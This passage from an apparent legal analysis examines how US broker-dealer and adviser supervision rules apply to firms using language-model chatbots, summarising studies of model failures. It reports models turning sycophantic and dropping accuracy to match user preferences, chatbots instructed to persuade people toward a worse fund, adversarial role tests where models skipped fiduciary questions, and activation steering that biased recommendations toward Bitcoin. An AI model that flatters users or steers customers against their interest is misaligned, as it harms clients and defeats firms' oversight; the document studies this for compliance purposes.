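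The SEC's staff and FINRA both paid special attention to contradictory answers. The SEC's staff gave the example of a client who wants a conservative strategy but would like to invest mainly in high-yield bonds, which are risky. They suggested that the software alert the client or flag the answers for someone at the firm. FINRA found that some firms averaged contradictory answers, which it called a poor practice. If one answer points to a risk level of 8 out of 10 and another to 2, the average of 5 may be far more risk than the customer can bear. FINRA considers it better to use the more cautious answer, but says firms should try to resolve the contradiction by asking the customer.

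Conversation is well suited to this. A chatbot can ask what the customer meant, explain why two of her answers conflict, and follow up on something she mentioned. It can also follow another of the staff's suggestions by explaining to clients who choose a different portfolio why the recommended one may suit them better. But nothing guarantees that it will do any of this. A form can require the customer to fill in every box before continuing, whereas a model may skip a question that it asked the previous customer. A firm could keep this advantage of the form by using fixed software to track which facts the model has collected and block any recommendation until the list is complete.

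Some of the older regulatory guidance is harder to follow in a chat. The SEC's staff warned robo-advisers not to imply that they consider information they ignore. Someone who has spent half an hour typing her circumstances into a chat will naturally assume that the answer takes all of them into account. FINRA also suggested contacting customers who frequently change their profiles to find out why. In a chat, a customer can keep rewording her situation until she gets the answer she wants, and the firm may never notice that her profile has changed.

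Oversight of the algorithm is the hardest part to apply to language models. FINRA wanted firms to check that the method suited the task, test the results before launch and regularly afterwards, and name the people responsible. It cited a comparison by the research firm Cerulli in which seven digital advice tools put between 51% and 90% of the same 27-year-old's retirement savings into shares. Those differences came from methods that each firm had chosen and could examine. A single firm's language model could give the same customer answers that vary by a similar amount.

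In September 2017 the SEC asked a robo-adviser for the formula that set each client's risk rating, and for recent changes to the code. A firm whose language model judges risk tolerance has no such formula to provide. It can share the model's instructions, test results and supplier's name, but these don't explain why one client got a higher rating than another. If the firm calculates the rating with fixed rules and uses the model only to gather the facts and explain the result, it can still answer the request. This seems to me the strongest legal argument for the mixed design that Origin describes.

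### Two answers for the 61-year-old

The customer described earlier has $240,000 in her employer's plan and $6,000 in cash, will retire in two years, and says that she "can handle risk". A bold chatbot might tell her that a growth fund is a good fit for the plan money because she is comfortable with risk. A cautious one might tell her not to put all of it into a growth fund, because she has little cash and may need to draw on the plan soon. It might suggest keeping several years' spending in cash and short-term bonds.

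| What the firm must show | Bold answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone understood the product | Possible, if staff have studied the fund | Possible, if staff have also studied the bonds |
| The advice fits this customer | Fails: it considers only her willingness to take risk | Much stronger, but her spending, debts and other income are unknown |
| The firm weighed alternatives and costs | Fails: it doesn't compare the fund even with what she owns now | Partial: it considers a mix, but not her plan's existing funds or their fees |
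| The trades are not excessive together | Not in doubt for a single move | Not in doubt for a single move |
| The firm's interest did not come first | Doubtful if the firm earns more when she moves | Doubtful if it steers her to the firm's own bond fund |

Disclosure and compliance are missing from the table because they depend on what the firm has done around the answer.

The customer's capacity for risk separates the two. If she needs $2,500 a month from her savings when she retires, her cash would last less than two and a half months. If the growth fund fell by 35% just before she retired, her $240,000 would become $156,000, enough for about five years of withdrawals instead of eight, ignoring any later growth. The fund would have to rise by 54% to recover, and she would be selling parts of it in the meantime. A 30-year-old with the same attitude to risk could wait for the fund to recover.

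The bold answer has some merit. Although she will retire in two years, money that has to last until she is 90 may need to grow. If she has a pension that covers her bills, a growth fund could be a reasonable choice for much of her savings, and the cautious answer could be too timid. But the chatbot had no information about a pension, and the firm can't rely afterwards on a fact it never asked for to justify the advice.

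The cautious answer has a milder form of the same defect, which is easy to miss because the advice sounds prudent. To meet the standard comfortably, the chatbot should ask what she spends, what other income she will have, what she owes, and what the plan money is invested in now and at what cost. It should make a recommendation only after she answers. That is four or five questions, about as many as in the shortest robo-adviser questionnaires that FINRA reviewed in 2015.

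## How do language models fail when they advise on money?

Language models often give sensible advice about money. Many of their failures are hard to spot in a single answer because they appear only when researchers ask the same question many times with one detail changed, or press the model over several messages. Almost all the evidence comes from tests with invented clients and paid participants, and very little comes from customers who lost money.

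### One answer decides most of the portfolio

The duty of care requires a firm to consider a customer's whole investment profile. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 1,000 fictional clients whose age, income, savings, debts, family, timeline and attitude to risk varied independently. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4) received each profile with a menu of 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Each model had to divide the client's money among the products and explain its choices.

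Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted each allocation from the client's details, and worked out how much of the prediction each detail accounted for. If detail *j* accounts for a share $s_j$, the concentration is

$$FC = \sum_j s_j^2$$

The score is 1 if a single detail accounts for everything, and 1/*k* if *k* details matter equally. GPT-4o scored 0.780 on how much to put into shares. Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88.2% of that prediction, which alone contributes 0.778. The client's age, income, savings and all other details added almost nothing to the score.

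GPT-5.4 was less one-sided. Risk tolerance accounted for 55% of its allocation to shares and 52% of its allocation to bonds, and the client's liquid assets had the most influence on how much it kept in cash. When Ross and Lo forced the models to search the web before answering, the 55% figure fell only to 51%, and GPT-5.4's portfolios became more alike from one client to the next.

Not all of this is clearly a fault. Two people in identical circumstances who feel differently about risk should get different portfolios, and Ross and Lo note that earlier researchers found the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate. They object that stated tolerance measures a client's willingness to take risk but not her capacity for it. I find that convincing for GPT-4o and less so for GPT-5.4. The independent sampling could also produce some odd clients, such as a 75-year-old with a plan of more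 than 30 years, so the study can't show how often real customers would get unsuitable advice.

A broker-dealer whose chatbot worked like GPT-4o would be at risk of breaching the care obligation. Its records might still look fine, because a model's explanation can include a client's debts even if those debts had no effect on the allocation.

### The same customer, asked twice

Relying on one answer about financial risk matters more because people answer inconsistently. In 2007 and again in 2009, a US government survey asked the same people to choose among four statements about how much financial risk they would take. Of those who answered both times, 41% chose a different statement in 2009.

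Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured how such changes affect a model's advice. They took 800 of these households and wrote two profiles for each, identical except for the risk answer. Seven recent models, queried in October 2026, recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in shares. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 4.

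For households whose answer had changed, the recommended percentage moved by an average of 24 to 35 points, depending on the model, or $58,000 to $84,000 on savings of $240,000. Sending an identical profile twice moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Random variation in a model's replies therefore mattered much less here than one line in the client's profile, although replies probably vary less when a model must give a single number than when it is in conversation.

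Some of the movement is justified, since attitude to risk ought to influence the advice. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treated each answer as the person's true attitude plus random error. The two rounds of answers had a correlation of $\rho = 0.47$, and the other facts in the profile explained a share $R^2 = 0.21$ of the differences in people's answers. The weight an adviser should give to the part of an answer that those facts don't predict is then

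$$\lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2} = \frac{0.47 - 0.21}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.33$$

If a client's answer changes by one level, the adviser should revise its estimate of her attitude by about a third of a level. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this rule implies.

That multiple depends on debatable assumptions. The rule counts every changed answer as error, though the 2008 financial crisis came between the two surveys and must have changed some people's minds. It also assumes that a model would treat the client's true attitude the way it treats an answer it is told is very reliable. If reliability is 0.8 instead of 0.47, Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows no clear excess, and the other six models still move 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should. The swing itself doesn't depend on these assumptions.

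Two easy fixes did not work well. Telling the models they were fiduciaries who must act in the client's best interest made little difference. Warning them that people answer the risk question unreliably reduced the swing for most models, but it also raised the recommended shareholding from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all risk. A firm that used this warning would override what its most cautious customers had told it, which could breach the duty of care in a new way.

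Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, a one-level change in the client's answer moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked about the change and the client said she had picked the wrong statement, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. Clients who confirmed the change still got different advice. Real customers may reply less clearly than scripted ones, but the result supports FINRA's 2016 view that firms should resolve contradictory answers by asking.

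These results are moderately reassuring for the 61-year-old who "can handle risk". In a further test on 100 households, the models recommended an average of 55% in shares to clients aged 60 and over who rated their willingness to take risk at 10 out of 10, against 85% for clients under 40. The models therefore take account of age, and seem unlikely to put all her savings into a growth fund if they are given her age. The advice was least stable for clients under 40. Across the 800 households, including those whose answers hadn't changed, it moved by an average of 20 points for this group and 10 points for clients aged 60 and over.

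### Going along with the customer

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on factual questions about company filings. Adding invented user preferences that pointed towards a wrong answer reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 87% to 49% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 89% to 55%. In about three quarters of its errors, GPT-5.2 did not acknowledge that the preferences had influenced its answer.

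Open disagreement lowered most models' scores less. When the user rejected the answer and proposed a wrong one, GPT-5.2 stayed at 87% and Opus 4.5 fell to 69%. In a harder test, where the models had to find the documents themselves, the invented preferences lowered GPT-5.2's score by 15 points but didn't lower Opus 4.5's. So the size of the problem depends a good deal on the model and the task, and both models have since had successors that Zhao and colleagues didn't test.

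A customer's preferences should affect the advice she gets, but not what a chatbot tells her about a company's accounts, a fund's costs or the fund's losses in 2022. If the chatbot understates a fund's risks because the customer said she likes the fund, the firm lacks a reasonable basis for recommending it, even if she is pleased with the recommendation.

Pressure can also make a model skip the questions it should ask. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) gave three models written instructions for the role of financial adviser, including a principle of fiduciary duty. GPT-5 mini played users whose goals conflicted with the instructions, such as someone who wants a quick answer about retirement money. Each adviser model went through 240 planned conversations of eight turns. GPT-5 mini also judged the replies, and its verdicts on clear breaches by the adviser matched human reviewers'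 verdicts 95.5% of the time.

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B clearly breached the fiduciary principle in 37.3% of conversations, Google's Gemma 4 31B in 23.7% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 9.4%. In one conversation, a model advised a user to move $500,000 into a savings account and sell assets that had risen in value, without first establishing the user's goals, time horizon or tolerance for risk. At a registered firm, this advice would breach the duty of care even if the savings account turned out to be a good choice.

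These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers designed the conversations to provoke failures. The models are also fairly small, and none is among the strongest now available. For a supervisor, the most useful finding may be that most clear breaches came early in a conversation, so a reviewer who reads only the first few exchanges would catch many of them.

### Promoting the wrong product

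A model's training may lead it to favour an investment without anyone at the firm having chosen that bias. In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wu (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rank Bitcoin against seven alternatives such as cash, gold and a share index fund. Each model ranked them ten times under each of eight descriptions of the purpose.

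The models had no fixed preference for Bitcoin. Its average rank out of 8, with 1 being the highest, was 6.1 when the question was about a reserve asset, 5.0 for reliable money, 3.0 for investment return, 1.5 for a crisis with controls on moving money abroad, and 1.2 for the needs of an autonomous AI agent. Some of these differences make sense, since an asset that is useful in a crisis may be a poor store of everyday savings. But a customer who is worried about a crash may get a more favourable answer about Bitcoin than one who asks the same thing calmly, which is a risk for the firm. If that answer became a recommendation, the firm would need a reason for it beyond the customer's choice of words.

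Wu also altered the internal workings of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Strengthening a pattern of activity linked to Bitcoin raised Bitcoin's share of the recommended portfolios by 5.2 percentage points, and weakening it lowered the share by 4.6 points. Ordinary customers won't use a model altered this way, but a supplier could make such a change, and a brokerage would not find it by reading its own instructions to the model.

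Instructions are the simpler way to steer a model, and they can be very effective. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran an online experiment in which people chose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index. Each fund charged a fixed fee on every purchase and a percentage of the final value. With $x$ as the amount paid in each time, $\beta$ as the fixed fee and $\alpha$ as the percentage, the better fund is the one with the higher value of

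$$(x - \beta)(1 - \alpha)$$

whatever the market does. Suppose fund A charges $1 and 5%, and fund B charges $5 and 1%. At $50 a time, A is better, by $46.55 to $44.55. At $200 a time, B is better, by $193.05 to $189.05. The choice has a right answer, but most people wouldn't see it at a glance.

A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised the share of people who chose the better of two funds by 23.6 percentage points when instructed to promote that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when instructed to promote the worse one, compared with people who got no advice. Human amateurs who earned a commission for promoting the worse fund did 13.6 points less harm than the chatbot. People who reported working as financial advisers were more persuasive than the amateurs but less persuasive than the chatbot.

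In one version of the experiment, the researchers presented the chatbot as the bank's own and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice. This made no detectable difference. The participants were choosing virtual funds online and might take more care with their life savings. Even so, the finding should worry a broker-dealer that plans to deal with its chatbot's conflicts mainly by disclosing them. Instructing the chatbot to promote the worse fund would breach both the care obligation and an adviser's duty of loyalty, and a notice above the chat window would not cure the breach.

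### How models compare with people

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) provide the most favourable evidence in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. After discarding 48 responses, they simulated the lifetimes of people who follow GPT-5.2's advice every year, with realistic pay, job losses and market returns.

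The advice would move most people closer to what economists recommend. In the simulation, almost everyone had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Nearly everyone owned shares, mostly through diversified funds rather than individual companies or cryptocurrency, and the proportion of their portfolios held in shares fell with age after 45. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

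GPT-5.2's advice was weaker on the details. It often relied on round numbers and rules of thumb, and it recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even when people had enough savings to avoid them. It also let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. A more detailed request that mentioned lifetime planning and the user's best interest improved the advice on spending but not on rebalancing. The drift would matter most where a regulated firm owes clients continuing advice, as advisers generally do.

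That study's baseline is what people do on their own, which is a low bar. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared models with professional advisers. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), 190 advisers and nine models each assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients and chose from seven portfolios.

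Most of the models were more cautious than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. Following the most cautious version's advice would turn £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation, and its lower risk did little to make up for the difference. But some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall pattern of recommendations. The advisers were also biased, tending to project their own investment preferences onto clients.

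A typical fee of 1% a year nearly erases the human advantage, reducing what the human recommendation yields to about £190,300. The study deducts no fee from the models' recommendations, which is fair for a free chatbot but overstates the returns from a paid service. The cheapest human planning described earlier would also cost the 61-year-old about 1% of her savings a year. But she is two years from retirement, so a 20-year projection for wealthy investors fits her poorly.

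Overly cautious advice can breach the duty of care, just as overly risky advice can. A portfolio that is too safe for a 35-year-old is unsuitable even if she is unlikely to complain about it.

### Women and men

Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 advised women to put a lower percentage of their money in shares than men. To find out why, they took requests that didn't reveal the writer's sex and added a line such as "I am a man". About two thirds of the gap in diversified share funds came from differences in what men and women had written. The rest arose because the model recommended more shares to men than to women who made identical requests. Adding labels for race instead left the recommendations essentially unchanged.

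The gap was much wider in India with an older model. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o for fictional people who made the same request but differed in sex, caste, education and other traits. GPT-4o also estimated each person's finances before and after the advice. In the first set of profiles, it estimated that men had 60.1% more wealth, income and savings than comparable women before the advice, and would have 46.8% more after following it. It also projected lower figures for people from disadvantaged castes. It more often suggested cautious saving and basic financial literacy to women, and investing and starting a business to men.

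When Mahajan added the person's home district, the projected gap between men and women shrank to 7.9%. Those profiles covered far fewer ages, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the drop suggests that the model relies less on stereotypes when it has other information. The estimates also partly reflect real inequality, because Indian men own more on average than Indian women.

That would be no defence for a US firm, since assuming the average for a customer's sex is no substitute for asking about her own finances. Even if the firm asked, some of the model's share of the gap in the US study might remain, because the requests that Choukhmane and colleagues labelled already described the person's finances. A firm can check for this by running its test questions twice, once labelled as coming from a man and once as coming from a woman.

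### Wrong facts about tax and pensions

The clearest errors are false statements of fact. In 2026 the British consumer group Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and to the AI summaries in Google's search results. Average accuracy marks ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. These percentages are converted from marks out of 20 and are not the share of answers that were correct.

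ChatGPT invented a savings product and sent a user looking for lost pensions to a public service that no longer exists. Copilot and Google's summaries gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Several chatbots answered with US information when the question did not mention Britain. The chatbots did well on simpler questions, such as how older homeowners can use equity release to borrow against their homes or sell part of them.

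OpenAI replied that its own tests with web search switched on gave different results, and Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. Google is right, so the ranking of the products means little. But a larger sample would not correct the individual errors, such as an expired tax rate, which anyone can check.

Chatbots can also miss customers' mistakes. In a 2025 test, Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. The allowance, which limits how much a UK saver can put into these tax-free accounts each year, was £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot pointed this out. Following ChatGPT's answer could have put the saver in breach of tax rules, according to Laughlin in *Can you trust AI?*. A questionnaire that capped the amount at £20,000 would have caught the error.

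Tax software has had similar trouble. In March 2024 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried the new AI assistants in TurboTax and H&R Block and found them wrong or unhelpful on up to half of his questions. The models behind such products have improved a great deal since then.

None of these companies owed the testers a duty under securities law. But if a brokerage misstated the tax on moving retirement savings, the error could undermine the whole recommendation and breach the care obligation. If the firm were an adviser, the SEC could also bring a fraud claim based on negligence.

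### What is known about harm to customers

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement concerns Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This contradicted another page of the airline's website, and Air Canada refused the refund.

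In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a little over C$800, including interest and fees. The airline had suggested, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

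The decision doesn't bind US courts or concern financial regulation. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot probably wasn't a language model like today's. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and a brokerage that blamed its chatbot for a false statement about a fund's withdrawal fee would face the same objection.

For banks, the main official account also predates the common use of language models in customer service. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that more than a third of Americans had used a bank's chatbot the year before. It described customers who got wrong information or could not reach a human, and warned that such failures could break consumer-protection law. Most of those chatbots relied largely on scripted replies, and some still do. Greubel and colleagues note that Bank of America's Erica, which has served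 nearly 50 million customers, uses predefined responses rather than generative AI.

There appears to be no public ruling that has made a US broker-dealer or registered adviser compensate a retail customer for a language model's advice, and no well-documented incident of that kind from 2025 or 2026. Regulators have punished firms over other kinds of faulty automation, such as Robinhood's account-approval software. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that customers have come to no harm. Most disputes between customers and brokers go to arbitration, where the parties can settle in private, and someone who loses money in a falling market may never suspect that the advice was at fault. Overcautious advice is even less likely to produce a complaint, because a customer who ends up with £189,100 never gets a statement showing the £230,700 she might have had.

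## What does the duty to supervise require?

The law requires only a reasonably designed supervisory system, and even a reasonable system will miss some violations, so a firm can supervise a language model properly and still give a customer bad advice. If a chatbot misstates a fee or recommends a fund without asking about debts, an examiner will ask who was in charge of it, what they checked, and what they did about the problems they found. Applying the rules to a chatbot is difficult because most of them assume a human gave the advice.

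### What Rule 3110 asks of a broker-dealer

FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, the main rule for broker-dealers, requires a firm to supervise its "associated persons", roughly its employees and anyone else who does securities business on its behalf. The firm must keep written supervisory procedures, which set out who supervises what and how. It must name a registered principal, someone qualified and registered to supervise others, for each type of business that requires broker-dealer registration. It must also assign every registered employee to a supervisor, though final responsibility for supervision stays with the firm.

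Supervisors may not supervise their own work or answer to someone they supervise. A firm too small to meet these requirements must document why, and how it complies with the rest of the rule. The firm must also stop conflicts of interest from weakening supervision, such as when the supervised person brings in a lot of revenue. By the same logic, a manager whose bonus depends on how many customers use the chatbot would be a poor choice to supervise it.

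A registered principal must review all of the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. FINRA lets firms use a risk-based review instead of examining each transaction in detail. Suppose a brokerage's chatbot leads to 400 transfers a day out of employers' retirement plans. At ten minutes each, a full review would take 67 hours. Software could instead flag customers over 55 who are moving more than half of their savings. If it flags 30, a principal can review their transfers in five hours. But the firm must be able to defend the filter. A filter that skipped small transfers, for example, would miss customers whose entire savings are $6,000.

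The firm must also review its written correspondence with customers to find complaints, instructions, messages about money or securities, and other subjects that the rules single out. A principal may delegate some of this work to unregistered staff but remains responsible for it. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date, and what the firm did about any significant problem. FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review", so a log showing that a principal clicked through 500 chats in ten minutes would prove very little. (Whether anyone must approve the answers in advance depends mostly on another rule, Rule 2210.)

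A customer who types that the chatbot's advice cost her $4,000 has made a written complaint. Rule 3110 requires the firm to have procedures to capture, acknowledge and respond to such complaints. An automatic apology is unlikely to be enough if nobody at the firm learns of the complaint.

### Testing the supervision

FINRA's *Supervision* describes Rule 3110 as operating together with Rules 3120 and 3130, which require firms to check whether their supervision works.

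Under Rule 3120, the firm names one or more principals to test its supervisory procedures and amend them where the tests show a need. The principals report the results to senior management at least once a year. They are testing the supervision, not the model. For example, they could mix 100 answers known to be unsuitable into the chats a reviewer reads. If the reviewer misses 30 of them, the firm has a problem to fix in its procedures, even if the chatbot gave no bad advice that month.

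Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify its compliance policies and supervisory procedures. The chief executive must also have discussed those processes with the chief compliance officer at least once in the previous 12 months. The certification gives the chief executive a personal reason to ask, before signing, how the firm tests its chatbot, although it is not a guarantee of any particular answer the chatbot gave.

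Annual testing suits language models poorly, because the firm may test a version in January that the supplier replaces in March. But annual tests are only a minimum, and Rule 3110's general standard still applies between them. The firm must also promptly amend its written procedures when its supervisory system changes.

### The compliance rule for advisers

Investment advisers have no rule as detailed as Rule 3110. The SEC's compliance rule, Rule 206(4)-7 under the Advisers Act, requires an adviser registered with the SEC to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Act, review at least once a year whether those policies are adequate and effective, and appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it said that advisers should consider extra reviews after events such as a change in their business arrangements.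 Switching to a new model would be a sensible time for one. An adviser registered only with a state has to follow that state's rules instead.

The compliance rule fits a chatbot more easily than Rule 3110 does because it covers violations by the adviser itself as well as by the people the adviser supervises. If Origin's chatbot gives a client careless advice, Origin has breached its own duty of care, regardless of how the chatbot is classified. An adviser can also break the rule by having inadequate policies, even before any client receives bad advice.

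### Liability for failing to supervise

Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 also lets the SEC sanction a broker-dealer that failed to supervise reasonably someone who then broke the securities laws. Section 203(e)(6) of the Advisers Act does the same for advisers, and related provisions cover individual supervisors. The sanctions range from censure to the loss of a firm's registration, and the SEC can bar an individual from the industry.

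Both sections contain the same defence, which has two conditions. First, there must have been procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation "insofar as practicable". Second, the supervisor must have carried out her own duties under those procedures and had no reasonable cause to believe that others were ignoring them.

Suppose the procedures tell a principal to read 50 chats a week and escalate any recommendation the chatbot made without asking about the customer's debts. If she does this and her sample misses a bad answer, she has a good defence, provided that 50 was a reasonable number. She loses that defence if she stopped reading the chats in July, and she may lose it if she kept reading but knew that the colleague who handled escalated cases was closing them unread.

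These sections apply only where "another person" committed the violation. A human adviser who forwards a model's unsuitable draft is such a person, but there may be none when a chatbot advises a customer directly. The SEC could point to the employee who wrote the chatbot's instructions or approved its launch, but it would have to show that the employee broke the law, not just that the model made a mistake.

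This gap mostly protects individual supervisors from the SEC and doesn't help the firm much. The SEC could charge a broker-dealer directly with violating Regulation Best Interest, or an adviser with breaching its fiduciary duty, and the statutory defence doesn't apply to those charges. A firm could therefore end up with less protection for its chatbot's mistakes than for its employees'. FINRA can also enforce Rule 3110 against a firm or a principal without proving that anyone committed a separate violation.

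### An employee's tool or the firm's system?

Several parts of Rule 3110 make little sense when applied to a model. Registered representatives must take part in a compliance meeting or interview every year. A firm that doesn't review all correspondence before sending it must train its associated persons in its procedures and document the training. Firms must also record the name of whoever prepared each outgoing message. A language model is not an associated person and has no licence. A firm can rewrite the model's instructions or switch it off, but can't fine it, and FINRA can't suspend it.

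One way around this is to treat the model as a named employee's tool, like a calculator or a word processor. The employee is then answerable for what the model writes, and the firm supervises the employee. It has to train her to use the model, assign her a supervisor, review her messages and discipline her if she sends drafts without checking them. This works well when a human adviser uses a model to draft letters, because the firm already does all of this.

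For a chatbot that answers customers directly, the same approach requires the firm to name someone as the author of conversations she has never seen. One advantage is that she will probably take the job seriously, because her own registration is at stake. But the chatbot could still give bad advice even if she followed every procedure, and the firm's supervision of *her* would then look faultless. The arrangement could also leave a junior employee to take the blame for senior managers' decisions about the product.

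The alternative is to treat the model as one of the firm's own systems. The wording of Rule 3110 supports this, since a firm's written procedures must cover "the types of business in which it engages" as well as the activities of its associated persons. On this reading, the firm has to write procedures for the business the model handles, put a principal in charge of that business, test the model before launch and after every important change, review the trades it leads to, and decide who can shut it down. But this approach can spread responsibility across a committee where nobody feels obliged to act.

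The two approaches differ in the case of the 61-year-old with $240,000 in her employer's plan. Suppose the supplier updates the model on a Tuesday, and on Wednesday the chatbot tells her to move the whole sum into a growth fund. The named employee followed the firm's procedures, which required her to read a sample of chats every Friday. If the chatbot is the employee's tool, there may be no failure of supervision. If it is the firm's system, an examiner would ask why the firm let a new version advise customers before anyone had tested it, and why such a large transfer went through without review.

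A firm that supervises only its employees can miss an error the model repeats, even when the model only writes drafts. If 300 advisers each receive one draft with the same wrong withdrawal rule, a reviewer who checks each adviser separately may find a single mistake each time, or none. Someone has to review the drafts together to see that the error comes from the model.

FINRA has not formally chosen between the two approaches, but its past cases support the system approach for customer-facing tools. *Regulatory Notice 21-29* reports that FINRA has disciplined firms that failed to oversee changes to a vendor's automated software for rebalancing accounts and allocating fees, which caused errors and extra charges for customers. FINRA faulted the firms' procedures for the software, not their control of a misbehaving employee. A firm that launches a chatbot would be wise to supervise it as a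 system and name a principal who answers for it, since Rule 3110 already requires a principal for each type of business.

### What FINRA has said about generative AI

*Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), FINRA's main statement on the subject, states that it creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. The existing rules apply whether a firm builds an AI tool, buys one, or gets one when a vendor adds it to a product the firm already uses. If a routine update adds a drafting assistant to a brokerage's e-mail software, the brokerage therefore has a new tool to supervise. FINRA also says firms should evaluate such tools before deploying them.

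The notice is most specific about firms that use generative AI to supervise, for instance to screen correspondence. Their procedures "should address" model risk management, data privacy and integrity, and the model's reliability and accuracy. But FINRA also writes that generative AI could affect "virtually every area" of a firm's obligations, so Debevoise's *FINRA Issues Brief Reminder on Managing Generative AI Risk in Supervisory Tools* (2024) is too narrow in presenting the notice as guidance on compliance surveillance.

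In the generative AI section of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA softened the wording. Procedures for AI used in supervision now "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. Most of the section's practical advice comes under the heading of things that firms "may want to consider", and the duties are the ones that already existed:

| Subject | What the rules require | What firms "may want to consider" |
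|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business | Formal approval by business and technical experts; tests of privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy |
| In use | A principal's review of transactions and correspondence, with written evidence | Monitoring of prompts and answers; regular human checks for errors and bias |
| Changes | Prompt amendment of written procedures when the supervisory system changes | A log of model versions and the dates of their use |
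| False statements | A reasonable basis for each recommendation; communications that don't mislead | A process for finding and reducing hallucinations |

A firm doesn't break a rule just by skipping something in the right-hand column. A two-person brokerage that uses a model only to summarise research could reasonably skip much of it. But a large brokerage still has to satisfy the middle column somehow, and if it neither tested its chatbot nor read any of its answers, it probably couldn't show that its system was reasonably designed.

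The 2024 notice encourages firms to ask FINRA for an interpretation where the rules are unclear. A firm could usefully ask whom the record should name as the person who prepared a chatbot's answer.

### What a firm can hand to the model's supplier

A firm stays responsible for work it outsources, a position FINRA set out in 2005 and repeated in Notice 21-29. If the firm would have to supervise an activity done in-house, it must also supervise it when a vendor does it, and its written procedures must cover the outsourcing. This includes work done by the vendor's own vendors, so if a brokerage buys its chatbot from a small software company that rents the model from OpenAI, the brokerage has to consider both companies.

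A supplier can host the model, store the conversations, run tests and perhaps screen the answers, but the firm itself must decide whether the results are good enough for its customers. FINRA has disciplined firms for failing to verify the expense ratios and past performance that a vendor supplied for investment options in retirement plans, after errors in those figures reached customers. A firm could commit the same violation if its chatbot quotes a fund's fees from vendor data that the firm hasn't verified.

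Notice 21-29 also lists many questions about vendors, though FINRA says these add no new obligations. Some are very relevant to language models, such as whether the contract requires the vendor to give timely notice of changes that will materially affect the firm, whether regulators can access the records, and whether the firm has reviewed the product's default settings. For example, a default that deletes chats after 30 days could leave the firm unable to review what its chatbot wrote.

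A small brokerage has little power to negotiate such terms with a company the size of OpenAI or Google, and it would learn very little about how the model answers questions on retirement savings by visiting the supplier's offices. Its most practical protection is to keep a few hundred test questions, run them on each new version of the model and hold back the update until someone has read the answers. If the supplier won't let it delay an update, the firm should run the questions as soon as the update arrives and be ready to switch the chatbot off.

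FINRA generally treats a vendor that carries out work requiring registration as an associated person of the brokerage, so the people doing the work must register. Recommending securities to customers normally requires registration, but FINRA has not said that a vendor does this merely by renting out a general-purpose model. Such a vendor has a good argument that it provides software and the brokerage gives the advice. That argument is much weaker for a vendor that writes the chatbot's instructions, picks the funds it may recommend and runs it under the brokerage's name.

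### What SEC examiners look for

The SEC's Division of Examinations publishes an annual list of what its examiners will focus on. According to its disclaimer, the *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) represents the views of staff and has no legal force, so a firm cannot violate the list itself. It directs examiners to check whether firms describe their AI accurately, whether their controls match what they have told investors, whether their automated advice is consistent with their duties, and whether they have adequate policies for monitoring their AI. A brokerage that advertises human review of its chatbot's answers should therefore expect an examiner to ask for the reviewers' records.

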